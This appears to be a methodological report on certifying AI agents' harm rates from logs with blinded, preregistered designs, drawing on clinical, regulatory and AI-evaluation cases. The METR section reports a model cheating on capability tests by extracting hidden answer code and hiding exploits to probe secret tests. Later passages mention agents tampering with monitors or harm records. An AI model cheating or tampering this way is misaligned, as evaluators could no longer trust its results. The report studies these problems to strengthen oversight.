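The odds of the preference score, F/(1 − F), correspond to the weight in an agent log. The odds are how many times likelier a patient's features are in one drug group than in the other, and the weight is the same ratio for the target and logging agents. A score between 0.3 and 0.7 therefore corresponds to a weight between 0.43 and 2.33.

In the worked example, only the deployments fall outside this range. The other runs make up 99% of the log and 92.5% of the target agent's behaviour, so the log easily passes the threshold that worked best for drugs. But a threshold based on the share of cases with good overlap doesn't protect a certificate when the harm is concentrated in the other cases, as it is here. Merging deployments with file edits even brings the whole log into the range. Conover and colleagues warn that a propensity model that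 omits important features can make overlap look sufficient when it isn't.

Balance is more informative here. The table compares the share of each kind of run in the reweighted log with its share of the target agent's behaviour, and gives the largest standardised difference.

| Specification | Certificate | Largest standardised difference | Below 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs, full weights | fail | 0 | yes |
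| Weights capped at 5 | pass | 0.098 | yes |
| Weights capped at 3 | pass | 0.20 | no |
| Editing and deployment merged | pass | 0.27 | no |
| Deployment runs dropped | pass | 0.40 | no |

An evaluator who fixed the 0.10 threshold in advance would have had to reject three of the four specifications that pass the agent. The merged specification fails only if the evaluator checks balance on deployments separately, which is a reason to check every recorded feature, not just those used in the weights. The cap of 5 meets the threshold even though it removes a fifth of the estimated harm. A threshold for average differences between patients is too lenient for rare and dangerous actions, so the evaluator still needs the allowance for behaviour that the cap cuts off.

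Calculating the power threshold requires the total number of events. In an agent log, this total gives the logging agent's harm rate and some indication of the target agent's, whereas in a drug comparison it doesn't show which group did better. An evaluator who wants to stay blind to safety outcomes should therefore plan with an assumed number of harms.

### Database studies compared with 32 trials

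Negative controls test only whether an analysis finds no effect when none exists. The RCT-DUPLICATE project tested analyses on real effects by using insurance records to imitate randomised trials. Wang and Schneeweiss (2023), in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, report results for 32 trials, chosen because the records contained their treatments, outcomes and main entry criteria.

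For each trial, the team wrote a matching protocol and checked that propensity-score matching could balance the key confounders to within 0.1 standard deviations. The database study also needed at least as much statistical power as the trial. During these checks, the team counted outcomes only for both treatments combined, the form of blinding that clinical trials use. It compared outcomes between treatments only after publicly registering the protocol. The FDA could see an audit trail throughout, according to Duke-Margolis (2022).

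| Measure of agreement | All 32 pairs | 16 close imitations | 16 less close imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the estimated effects | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion about significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference no larger than chance would explain | 75% | 88% | 69% |

The agreement is good but less secure than the correlations suggest. Removing one or two unusual pairs moved the overall correlation to between 0.44 and 0.86. The second row includes partial agreement, and only 56% of all pairs agreed fully. The team also came up with the split between close and less close imitations after the main analysis. However, disagreement doesn't always mean the database study was wrong, since trials of the same question sometimes disagree too.

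Several pairs differed because the records didn't allow the database study to address the same question as the trial. In the IMPACT trial of treatment for chronic lung disease, the drug lowered the rate of flare-ups (ratio 0.85), while the database study found a higher rate (ratio 1.13), and both results were statistically significant. Patients in the trial had to stop their existing maintenance treatment when they joined, which may have caused flare-ups that ordinary patients didn't have. In three other trials, treatment began in hospital, and the insurance records contain no data on drugs given there. The database studies could include only patients who survived to discharge, so they missed the drug's early effect.

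Agent logs can have the same problem. If a person approved every risky action in the log but nobody will do so after the new agent is deployed, the weighted harm rate estimates harm under supervision. No balance check on the recorded features will detect this.

Wang and Schneeweiss also used 35 control outcomes, and 83% gave the expected result. But the control results poorly predicted whether an individual study would agree with its trial. Five of the six studies with an unexpected control result still agreed strongly with their trials. Their tables also show six study-trial pairs whose effects differed by more than chance would explain, and in five of them the control had given the expected result. Most studies had only one or two controls, far fewer than Schuemie recommends, so these results don't show how well a large set would work.

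The registered protocols kept the team from adjusting its designs to database results, but for 30 of the 32 trials, the trial's result was already public. The other two trials are a cleaner test because the team finished its studies before the results came out. Both studies agreed with their trials on all three yes-or-no measures. For one of them, the agreement is weak evidence because the trial's interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, and almost any plausible estimate would have fallen inside it.

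The FDA paid for the project. Schneeweiss consulted for Aetion, whose software ran the analyses, and received grants from two drug companies.

A meta-analysis, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (2026), found similar agreement. In 79% of pairs, the two results differed by no more than chance would explain, and 69% of the database estimates fell inside the trial's interval. A later correction made small changes to the meta-analysis's numbers.

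RCT-DUPLICATE had no comparison group of analysts who could see the outcomes while designing their studies. The nearest substitute is an earlier review, cited in the *Concordance* paper, of 16 comparisons in which studies of routine health data were published before the corresponding trials. Those studies markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment, while the average difference between study and trial results in RCT-DUPLICATE was close to zero. Fixed protocols may have contributed to this closer agreement, but so may better designs, the choice of trials that were easy to imitate, and knowledge of the trial results.

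### What controls for agent logs could look like

The following is a proposal, not an established practice. Because a certificate concerns a single agent, the evaluator must be able to learn how often a negative control event occurs under that agent without using weights. Events that neither that agent nor the agent that produced the logs can influence meet this requirement.

In the earlier example, 10 logged deployments were to customers' systems and 90 to internal ones, while the target agent would deploy equally often to both. Suppose the log doesn't record which systems customers use. The company runs security scans on a fixed timetable, and a scan falls within a day of 60% of the tasks on customers' systems and 20% of those on internal ones. The evaluator shows the target agent 2,000 recorded tasks and notes the 150 or so in which it chooses to deploy, without carrying anything out.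 According to the timetable, a scan fell within a day of about 40% of these tasks, compared with 24% of the logged deployments, which all have the same weight. The gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so the evaluator would have a warning that a confounder is missing before anyone looks at the harms.

The evaluator has to check the control separately for the kinds of run with large weights, because across all runs the scan rate estimated from the weighted log would be 39%, and the gap would be too small to notice. The control must also be common, because an event that follows 1% of deployments would occur too rarely to reveal a difference.

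Negative controls are outcomes, so an evaluator who uses them is blind only to the outcome of interest. Using them is safe only if they don't reveal that outcome. A failed deployment might stop a scan from finishing, so the evaluator should use scheduled scans rather than completed ones. Run length and error counts would be bad controls because the agent affects them.

EASE would also need changing, because it counts overestimates and underestimates equally. If biases average zero and EASE is at the accepted threshold of 0.25, bias alone will make one estimate in twenty at least 40% too low, so an agent with a true harm rate of 2.5% could appear to meet a limit of 1.5%. Certifiers should instead add an allowance to the estimated harm rate, using the controls to judge how much too low it could be.

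Companies could also copy RCT-DUPLICATE by using an old agent's log to certify its successor, then comparing the result with the harm the successor later caused. To measure the effect of blinding, they could give the same old logs to two groups of evaluators, hide the logged harms from one group until it had fixed its specification, and count the false passes in each group. Neither group should know what harm the successors caused.

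## How blinding has been enforced in court, in device regulation and in AI research

To keep evaluators blind, somebody has to withhold the outcomes from them rather than just ask them not to look. That person also has to record the design in a form that nobody can change unnoticed, and let an outsider check both. Researchers have attempted this in a lawsuit, in applications to sell medical devices and in studies run by AI agents.

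### Smokers and never-smokers in the tobacco litigation

In the 1990s, American states sued cigarette makers over the cost of treating smokers. Experts estimated that cost by comparing smokers with people who had never smoked, often using a 1987 federal survey of nearly 30,000 adults. Rubin, who worked on the litigation, used the same survey to build comparable groups without looking at anyone's illnesses or medical bills.

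He compared current smokers and former smokers separately with never-smokers of the same sex, which made four comparisons. He estimated each person's propensity score, here the chance of being a smoker, from 146 covariates. These included age, education, seat belt use and how often friends visited, along with squares and products of some covariates.

Rubin judged the groups by benchmarks from earlier research. Their average scores should differ by less than half a standard deviation. The variances should be about equal, and a ratio of 2 or one-half is far too extreme. The same limits apply to the part of each covariate that the score doesn't explain.

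Beyond these limits, regression, the usual way to adjust for remaining differences, becomes unreliable. In Rubin's earlier work with William Cochran, regression removed 100–108% of the bias when the variances were equal. When one variance was twice the other and the averages were half a standard deviation apart, it removed between 72% and 292%. At 292%, the adjusted estimate is wrong by almost twice the original bias, in the opposite direction.

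For each of the 3,510 men who smoked, Rubin looked for never-smokers with a score within 0.2 standard deviations and picked the one most similar in age, education, body mass index and survey weight. He set aside the 787 never-smokers left over. He then sorted the matched men into subclasses by score so that he could compare similar men within each subclass.

| Male current smokers and never-smokers | Gap between average scores, in standard deviations | Ratio of variances | Covariates whose unexplained variances have a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 |
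|---|---|---|---|
| Full survey | 1.09 | 1.00 | 57% |
| Matched, original score | 0.08 | 1.16 | 90% |
| Matched, score re-estimated | 0.39 | 1.33 | 88% |
| Two subclasses | 0.18 | 1.36 | 98% |
| Ten subclasses | 0.07 | 1.12 | 100% |

The rise from 0.08 to 0.39 shows how a diagnostic can flatter the procedure that used it. The original score is one particular combination of the covariates, and matching made the groups similar on that combination. Re-estimating the score finds the combination on which the matched groups still differ most. Rubin compares this leftover difference to the chance imbalance in a randomised experiment, and a rough calculation agrees. With p covariates and n people in each group, random assignment would typically produce a gap on a newly fitted score of about

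√(2p / n) = √(2 × 146 / 3,510) = 0.29

and the survey's uneven weights would push this higher. So most of the 0.39 could be chance. An evaluator who sets a threshold for a re-estimated score has to allow for the number of covariates and the size of the log, or even a perfectly randomised log could fail.

Rubin also tried weighting the matched people by the inverse of their propensities. For male former smokers, the gap between averages fell to 0.08, but the ratio of variances was 0.22, because one person had a propensity near zero and so an enormous weight. With ten subclasses, the ratio was 1.31. A plan that checked only averages would have missed the problem. Rubin suggested using subclasses for the most extreme scores and weights for everyone else, but he knew of no study of this combination.

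Improving one benchmark can also worsen another. Among women who smoked, going from one subclass to ten reduced the gap from 0.35 to 0.05 but raised the ratio of variances from 1.18 to 1.70. Rubin gives no rule for when to stop. A blind comparison of two groups can do without one, but a certificate needs one because some choices predictably lower the harm rate even when made blind.

Rubin would normally exclude a smoker who resembled no never-smoker, because any conclusion about that person would rest on extrapolation. In the litigation he could not legally exclude smokers, so he would have kept such a person and acknowledged the difficulty. This proved unnecessary because every smoker had a match. A certificate for everything an agent does cannot exclude any of the agent's actions either, and agents often do things that the log barely covers.

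Rubin fixed the groups but not the final analysis, although he thought the most principled approach would also specify the analysis before anyone saw outcomes. The outcomes were part of a survey that other experts in the litigation had already analysed. Rubin states that he and his colleagues completed the design without access to them, but he describes no custodian, access record or outside check. An opposing expert with the survey could recompute every balance figure, but had no way to confirm that nobody on Rubin's team had looked at the outcomes during the design.

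### The two-stage procedure for medical devices

Companies often test a new medical device against past patients instead of a randomised control group. Yue's *Minimizing Bias in Observational Comparative Clinical Studies* describes a company that sent the FDA two propensity models for the same study. The model with 10 of the 35 covariates led to a "significant" result, and the model with 15 did not. The company had built both while it could see the outcomes. There are about 184 million ways to choose 10 covariates from 35, and the FDA couldn't know how many models the company had tried.

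Yue, a statistician at the agency, describes a procedure that she and two colleagues published in 2014 to prevent this. In the first stage, before the study starts, the company chooses the control group, names the covariates, plans the sample size and picks a propensity-score method. It also names an independent statistician and sets up firewalls to keep them from seeing outcomes. The company has to accept that it may later need a different control group or more patients.

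The second stage begins once all the patients have enrolled. The independent statistician estimates the propensity scores, checks balance, recalculates the study's power and writes the final analysis plan. The company and the FDA then agree on the design, and nobody analyses the outcomes until they have done so.

Timing helps enforce the blinding because the statistician works while doctors are still following the patients, so many outcomes in the device group don't exist yet. Past patients' outcomes do exist, which is why the firewall is needed. An agent log is usually complete before certification begins, but when people or a grading model have to judge which runs were harmful, the evaluator can recreate this advantage by fixing the specification before they do.

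In an illustration of the procedure, a company has 250 patients with the device and 1,000 possible controls from a registry. The statistician ranks all 1,250 by propensity score and finds that the lowest fifth contains 250 controls and no device patients. The statistician can drop those controls, re-estimate the scores and confirm that the study still has enough power. But Yue discourages dropping device patients, because doing so could change the population for whom the device is intended.

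That is close to the rule Rubin faced in court, where a designer could discard people from the comparison pool but not the people the decision was about. An evaluator can likewise discard logged runs that the target agent would never produce, because they have zero weight. But the certificate has to cover behaviour that the target agent will show, even if only through an allowance for possible harm.

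Other FDA reviewers, Li, Mukhi and Yan, add details that matter for agent logs in *Statistical Study Design Considerations for Medical Device Clinical Studies*. They start the second stage only after the covariate data are cleaned and locked, advise companies to talk to the FDA before unblinding, and warn against dropping covariates to make the overlap look better.

*Statistical and Regulatory Issues with the Application of Propensity Score Analysis* (Yue, 2007) uses an invented study of 200 patients, based on Yue's experience as a reviewer, to show how leaving out a covariate can make overlap look better without making the groups more comparable. Most of the controls had received treatment in the early 1990s, and care had changed a great deal since. With enrolment date among the covariates, the fifth of patients with the highest propensity scores contained 40 device patients and no controls,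 and the lowest fifth contained one device patient and 39 controls. Leaving out the date raised the number of device patients in the lowest fifth from one to 11, but the two groups were still as far apart in time as before.

Treatment succeeded for 66% of the device patients and 39% of the controls, a significant difference in standard tests that adjusted for the propensity score. But Yue concluded that the groups overlapped too little for any comparison to be meaningful. She added that submissions often leave out the balance checks that would show whether the adjustment worked.

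### Fixing the limit as well as the design

A certificate most resembles a single-arm device study, which compares one group of patients with a fixed performance goal. Li and colleagues prefer a medical or scientific society to set this goal on clinical grounds. If a company derives the goal from its planned sample size or from the device's own earlier results, meeting the goal doesn't show that the device is safe. Likewise, an evaluator who knows that the bound in the worked example is 1.64% could find reasons for a limit of 1.7%. The plan therefore has to include the harm limit and a reason for it that doesn't depend on the agent under evaluation.

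They also advise against combining the goals for several subgroups into one weighted average, because a device can meet the average and still miss the goal for one subgroup. The agent in the worked example has an estimated harm rate of 1.23% overall and 10% when it deploys software. It would qualify for a certificate at 1.5% if the log were larger and the rates were the same. A company that needs deployments to be safe should set a separate limit for them in advance.

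The FDA's *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025) describes an implant that the agency approved mainly on the basis of a foreign registry with hundreds of patients. The company compared these patients' results with goals derived from outside sources, which were published studies and an American registry of a similar device. It had defined the analysis in advance.

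In the same guidance, issued in December 2025, the agency recommends that companies finish the protocol and analysis plan before reviewing outcomes, and state in the submission whether they did so. Companies should have no access to outcome results while writing the protocol. They should also consider hiding outcomes from people who build propensity models or measure how much data is missing. Every revision should have a date, a time stamp and a reason.

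The FDA also wants companies to settle their definitions before the analysis, because small differences in a definition can have large effects on the results. For example, requiring two recorded diagnoses of a heart attack instead of one could greatly reduce the number of cases. Harm in an agent log should also be defined in advance, because the verdict may depend on whether a deleted file counts as harm if the agent restored it a minute later.

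These are recommendations, not legal requirements, and the guidance on protocols doesn't mention an independent statistician. Under the two-stage procedure, the company names that statistician, which limits the statistician's independence. The procedure's main strength is that the FDA agrees to a specific design before anyone analyses the outcomes, which makes later changes visible. Yue expects it to reduce disputes and speed up reviews, but she offers no measurements of either.

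### AI agents that analysed 324 finance papers

AI agents make one kind of blinding easier because a researcher can start a fresh agent for each task and give it only the files it needs. Gao and Xiao (2026) did this on a large scale in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, which covers 324 papers based on 13 natural experiments (events, such as new laws, that affect some firms and not others). For each paper, agents rebuilt the data where necessary, reproduced the main result and then estimated it under a grid of other defensible specifications, usually about 190.

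Such choices can greatly affect the results. On average, only 25% of specifications kept the direction of the published effect and were statistically significant at the 10% level. Among claims that the agents reproduced, 81% held under the paper's own specification. On average, 64% of specifications with one changed choice supported the claim, compared with 47% of those with three or more. In one paper, the claim held under every specification that used one estimator but only 2% of those that used another.

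Gao and Xiao caution that a claim with little support isn't necessarily false, since some alternatives add noise or measure something slightly different. The figures still matter for certification because evaluators who test a certificate by changing one setting at a time will tend to overestimate its robustness. Readers also can't rely on published reports to disclose the important choices. The papers didn't mention 42% of the choices that an agent judged most threatening to their claims.

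In Gao and Xiao's test on ten published studies, an agent called the choice auditor graded the options and fixed the statistical test before any agent estimated the alternatives. It also selected the four to eight choices that each grid would vary. The agents that rebuilt and reviewed the data could not regress the outcome on the treatment.

The blinding was only partial, because the choice auditor could read both the published and reproduced results before it fixed the grid. An evaluator in the same position would know that the agent fails at 1.64% with full weights, and could tell without further results that capping the weights of harmful runs would help it pass. For a certificate, the evaluator has to fix the specification before computing the first estimate, not just before computing the alternatives.

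The agents that rebuilt the data could also see the outcomes and the treatment, so only a written rule stopped them from relating the two. Withholding a file is safer when the task allows it, but a model may still reproduce results from its training data. Gao and Xiao think most of the 324 papers were probably in their models' training data, and they couldn't tell whether an agent was analysing a paper or reproducing it from training. A company that uses AI analysts to design a certificate should prefer a model that finished training before the logged runs.

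Their record-keeping is a better model for certification than their blinding. At each checkpoint, a script logged the decision and a hash of every file involved. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. No agent checked its own work, and another agent recalculated three randomly chosen specifications from each grid.

They also recorded what went wrong:

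- They made a few decisions outside the agents' rules. The logs of 99 papers contain their notes on these decisions and on routine events such as restarts. In five cases, they allowed an extra attempt at reproducing the main result, and three of those attempts then met the standard.
- They restarted 91 runs, mostly after a usage limit, a crash or the end of a session.
- They discarded outputs from 35 runs and moved them to folders that no agent was allowed to read. In two runs, the agents had replied to a message instead of doing the analysis, and in two others an automatic check had accepted an incomplete grid.
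- The final audits left 108 serious problems unresolved across 69 papers, and 14 of these could change estimates.

Without this list, a reader might assume that all 324 finished analyses had run as planned. Gao and Xiao published the prompts and scripts, so others can inspect the method. But they ran the system themselves and analysed each paper only once, so it is unclear how much another choice auditor would have changed the grids.

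### Preregistration and its effect on results

Researchers can go further by filing a plan publicly before they collect any data. Vaccaro (2026) proposes this in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* for studies that use language models as participants, for example in economic games. Researchers running such experiments have many choices to make, including the model, the prompt's wording and what to do when a model refuses to answer.

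Vaccaro ran a simulated study of anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across 2,430 combinations of settings. A researcher could have reported humanlike anchoring "across three models" by choosing which combinations to show.

Researchers using her template specify the exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, the main outcome, the statistical test and the rules for excluding responses. If another model scores the answers, the researcher also has to fix that model's version and instructions. This applies to agent logs too, because a grading model often labels which runs were harmful, and a new version of it could change the number of harms even if the weights stay the same.

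The template also includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried before registering. This is Vaccaro's answer to the objection that a researcher could try many versions and then register only the one that worked. She concedes that a dishonest researcher can still lie, but thinks a detailed record makes lying riskier.

John Horton and colleagues have questioned whether registration helps when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that registration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because expense no longer discourages researchers from trying one setting after another. She also argues that open code lets others repeat the final analysis but doesn't reveal what was tried before it. These problems are worse in certification from logs, because reanalysing a finished log costs even less than running a new experiment.

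Vaccaro cites three studies, published between 2019 and 2024, as early evidence that preregistration changes results. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than others, as one would expect if registration limited selective analysis and reporting. But this is weak evidence of cause because researchers chose whether to register, and those who did may be more careful in other ways or study different questions.

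The level of detail in a registered plan probably matters a great deal. If the company with two propensity models had registered only its hypothesis and its intention to adjust for propensity scores, both models would have been consistent with the plan, and the company could have reported the favourable one as preregistered. A plan that named the covariates would have ruled out at least one of the models.

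Registration before data collection is impossible for a log that already exists. Researchers using Vaccaro's template attest that they haven't started collecting data. An evaluator of an existing log can attest only that they haven't seen the outcomes. That is harder for others to believe, so access records become more important.

### A protocol for an agent log

The steps below suggest a way to adapt these practices to certification, and they need testing as a whole. They involve a design team that chooses the specification, a custodian who holds the outcomes, and an outside reviewer. The custodian should not report to anyone who gains from the agent's approval.

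1. **Open a public entry.** Before anyone prepares the log, the company registers the target agent's version, the log it will use, the definition of harm, the harm limit and the confidence level. The entry gets a number and stays public whatever happens next.

2. **Separate the files.** The custodian gives each run a random identifier and shuffles the order, since a log sorted by incident would give the harms away. One file contains the design data. A second contains the safety outcomes and everything that might reveal them, such as stop reasons, error messages and later steps. The custodian calculates the weights, and withholds them if they would show which runs a monitor had stopped early. The design team must then write its rules without seeing the weights.

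3. **Record the fingerprints.** The custodian sends the reviewer a hash of each file. Nobody can then replace the outcomes later without the reviewer noticing. If somebody still has to judge which runs were harmful, the custodian postpones this until the plan is final, and the graders work without seeing the weights.

4. **List who already knows.** Engineers who dealt with the ten failed deployments can't design the specification, however honest they are. They can explain which kinds of action tend to be dangerous, provided they do so in writing and draw on earlier logs. The design team works in an environment with no access to incident reports or internal chat, and the system records every file that anyone opens.

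5. **Design, and keep every attempt.** The team can try as many trimming rules, caps and covariate sets as it likes. The system saves each one automatically, with its effective sample size, its dropped share and the reason for abandoning it.

6. **File the plan as a program.** The program takes the two files and returns a verdict. The team tests it on made-up outcomes, including some from simulated agents that should fail. The reviewer checks the allowances for trimmed or capped behaviour, agrees to the design and stores the program's hash with a time stamp.

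7. **Unblind once.** The custodian or the reviewer runs the program on the real outcomes, and the company publishes the result under the original entry, even if it is "inconclusive".

| Material | Design team | Custodian | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design data | from the start | from the start | from the start |
| Safety outcomes and whatever reveals them | after the verdict | from the start | after the company files the plan |
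| Record of attempts and file access | adds to it but cannot delete | adds to it but cannot delete | at any time |

Blind attempts need no statistical correction, but step 5 saves them so that the reviewer can see whether the team's choices lean towards a pass. The final specification alone wouldn't show that the team tried eight caps and kept the lowest, or dropped a covariate that had given deployments a larger weight.

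Before unblinding, the team can amend the plan as long as it dates and explains each change. It refiles the program, and the old version stays on record. A team member who accidentally learns an outcome reports it and stops working on the design, and the reviewer decides whether the remaining members can continue.

Amendments after unblinding need much stricter rules. In the worked example, the agent fails with ten harmful deployments and would pass with eight. Suppose an engineer says that two of the ten were safety drills on a copy of the system and shouldn't count. This may well be true, but nobody would have looked for drills among the harmless runs. The custodian should have someone who can't see outcomes search the whole log for drills by a written criterion, and then remove either all of them or none.

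Gao and Xiao's rule for checking reproductions is useful for handling programming errors. Their auditor had to write down each suspected error and the evidence for it before calculating how much a correction would change the result. A certifier can do the same, then publish the results with and without the correction. If the correction turns a fail into a pass, the reviewer should decide whether to accept it, and new runs would be better evidence than either result.

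The public entry from step 1 keeps a record of evaluations that nobody finishes. Without it, a company could commission five certificates from five separate logs, cancel four when early results were bad, and present the fifth. For an agent just over the limit, the chance of at least one false pass would be about 23% instead of 5%, even if every evaluator had been perfectly blind. Clinical trials have a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, with more than half a million entries. A similar register for agents would keep each cancelled evaluation visible, with its date, the reason, the name of whoever stopped it and whether that person had seen any outcomes.

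## AI evaluations in which an analytic choice changed the result

AI evaluators rarely follow anything like this protocol. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. But a few evaluators have published how different analytic choices affected their results. The three cases below come from safety benchmarks, a test of a new model's abilities, and a treatment policy learned from hospital records.

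Such cases can't show how often evaluators steer their results, because an evaluator who tries three scoring rules and reports only the best one leaves no case to count. They also can't show intent, because an evaluator who picks a rule for convenience can write the same report as one who picks it for its result.

### The scoring method in a preregistered study

Companies often run a language model inside a scaffold, a program that splits up tasks, gives the model tools or uses a second copy to check its answers. Gringras tested whether scaffolds change scores on safety benchmarks. The study ran six models, directly and through three scaffolds, on benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), and scored 60,112 answers.

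Before collecting data, Gringras registered the hypotheses, the main statistical model and the scoring rules, and listed 29 analytic choices that researchers could reasonably make differently. The main specification curve varies only three choices (which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and how to treat unreadable answers), which gives 18 specifications. An exploratory curve varies nine choices and has 384 specifications, although the registered plan called for 1,000 to 2,000.

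The registered plan called for a language model to judge each response to the refusal benchmark, which has 375 harmless prompts that a model should answer and 125 prompts that it should refuse. In an earlier version of the paper, Gringras instead searched the responses for typical refusal phrases. Across 11,622 responses, the agreement score between the two methods was only 0.35 out of 1. The revised paper compares the two methods on five exploratory findings.

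| Apparent finding | Keyword search | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in refusals of harmless prompts under one scaffold | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
| Collapse in three-way agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| "Boundary softening" in DeepSeek's model | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Rate of information leaking into the scaffold's internal calls | 39.3% | 4.4% |
| Types of safety behaviour | three distinct types | distinct only on clear-cut prompts |

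Only the first finding stayed much the same. Gringras explains that keyword search can mistake a scaffolded model's long reasoning for partial compliance. The errors therefore depended on the scaffold and looked like effects of the scaffold in the comparison. If they had been equally common with and without scaffolds, they would largely have cancelled out. Errors can't cancel this way in a certificate for a single agent, because there is no comparison.

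Registration didn't prevent the departure, but it determined which score should count when the two disagreed. Without it, Gringras could have defended either score. The judge can make mistakes, though. A second model agreed with it on 94.7% of 3,451 checked records, but a third model's agreement score was only 0.49 for this benchmark, on a much smaller sample.

The treatment of unreadable answers also changed one result. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave unreadable answers to 1.0% of multiple-choice questions when asked directly and 3.4% under ReAct, a scaffold that alternates reasoning with tool use. ReAct lowered Gemini's safety score by 1.6 points if these answers count as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if the evaluator drops them. ReAct itself caused some of the unreadable answers, so dropping them is not just ordinary data cleaning. Gringras reports both versions.

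Small effects also depended on other analytic choices. In the main analysis, a scaffold with a critic that reviews each answer lowered average safety by a statistically significant 0.8 points. In the exploratory curve, 74% of specifications showed a significant improvement instead. Leaving out one model, Claude Opus 4.6, made the main result non-significant. Gringras had decided in advance to treat effects within 2 points of zero as negligible, and the main estimate met that standard however the refusals were scored.

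The largest effect came from the map-reduce scaffold, which breaks a question into parts, has separate calls answer them, and combines the answers. It lowered average safety from 75.9% to 68.6%, and the drop was significant in all 18 specifications. But the scaffold usually left out the answer options when it broke up multiple-choice questions. Restoring them recovered 40–91% of the loss for four of the five models tested, and none of it for Llama 4. All 18 specifications shared this omission, so comparing them couldn't reveal it.

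Gringras then compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions, fixing the design before collecting the new data. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored highest in the multiple-choice version, resisting the user's opinion in 57% of its answers, compared with 42% for Opus. In the open-ended version, Opus led 75% to 60%. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the reversal may not come from the format alone.

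Some scoring errors can only be found by looking at outcomes. Gringras read responses next to their scores and found two programming mistakes, one of which had created a false 48-point gap on a test of factual knowledge. A design team that can't see outcomes would have missed both. In the protocol for agent logs, the people who grade the runs can make this check, since they see the outcomes but not the weights.

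### Cheating runs as failures, missing data or successes

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer, and it also hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about a secret set of tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

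| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR could have followed its existing rule for cheating and reported 11.3 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, that figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR instead published all three estimates and called none of them robust.

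Discarding the cheating runs can inflate the success rate, because it excludes runs based on how they ended. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times and solves it honestly in three attempts. It gets stuck in the other seven and cheats in six of those. Discarding the six leaves three successes in four runs, or 75%, although the model solves the task honestly only 30% of the time. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives the correct rate in this example.

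Counting cheating runs as failures can also be wrong. If the model cheated in six of the ten runs at random, before finding out whether it could solve the task, the four honest runs would contain 1.2 successes on average. Discarding the cheating runs would then give the correct 30%, while counting them as failures would give 12%. The right treatment depends on why the model cheats, which can't be determined from the scores.

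Discarding cheating attempts also removes a task if the model cheats in every attempt. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way, which helps explain why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The estimates depend on METR's ability to detect cheating, because any cheating it missed would still count as success.

An evaluator who drops aborted runs from an agent log makes the same mistake. The evaluator has to specify in the plan how to treat such runs before anyone knows how many there are. The plan should also account for the direction of the claim. Counting cheating as failure makes it easiest to conclude that a model's abilities are below a dangerous level. Under the standard rule, Sol's estimate would fall below a 24-hour limit, but the upper end of its interval, 40 hours, would exceed it. For a certificate about harm, the corresponding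 cautious rule is to count a run as harmful if the agent tampered with the monitor or the harm record.

METR still concluded that Sol was unlikely to be far beyond other leading models or to be able to fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

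### A reward that included the patient's prognosis

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used a Korean registry of about 129,000 stroke patients to ask whether a learned policy could prescribe better than doctors. Most of the analysis covers 44,894 patients treated after national guidelines changed in 2018. The policy chose among six drug combinations, mainly to prevent clots. Evaluating the policy from patient records is the same kind of problem as evaluating a new agent from another agent's log.

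Weighting failed immediately, with an effective sample size of 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the log, and a largest weight of nearly a quadrillion. This happened mainly because the policy prescribed anticoagulants alone much more often than the doctors, who did so for only 2.5% of patients. Rhee therefore used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the total reward that patients would receive under the policy.

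The reward depended mostly on each patient's disability after three months, scored from 0 to 6. With a typical version of this reward, the policy appeared slightly better than the doctors, and the difference was barely significant. Rhee then added a penalty for patients whose condition worsened sharply within 72 hours. This penalty is reasonable, and it made the result look much stronger (p = 0.0002).

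Rhee suspected that the reward was measuring how ill patients had been on arrival. Sicker patients receive different treatment and end up with worse disability, so differences in severity could look like an effect of treatment. To test this, Rhee predicted each patient's disability from their condition before treatment, subtracted the prediction from the final outcome, and repeated the analysis. The same adjustment could apply to the penalty for early deterioration.

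| Reward | Estimated improvement over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| Standard, with deterioration penalty | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Final outcome adjusted for prognosis, no penalty | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| Final outcome adjusted, penalty unadjusted | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Both adjusted | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |

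The policy looks significantly better than the doctors, significantly worse, or about the same, depending on the reward. Even the best result is small, since one point on the disability scale corresponds to 0.167. The pattern was similar for disability after one year, where the estimate fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004 after adjustment. In a simpler comparison of patients who did and didn't receive statins, the difference also shrank by 75%, and by 90% among the 22% of patients with good overlap, although a small significant difference remained.

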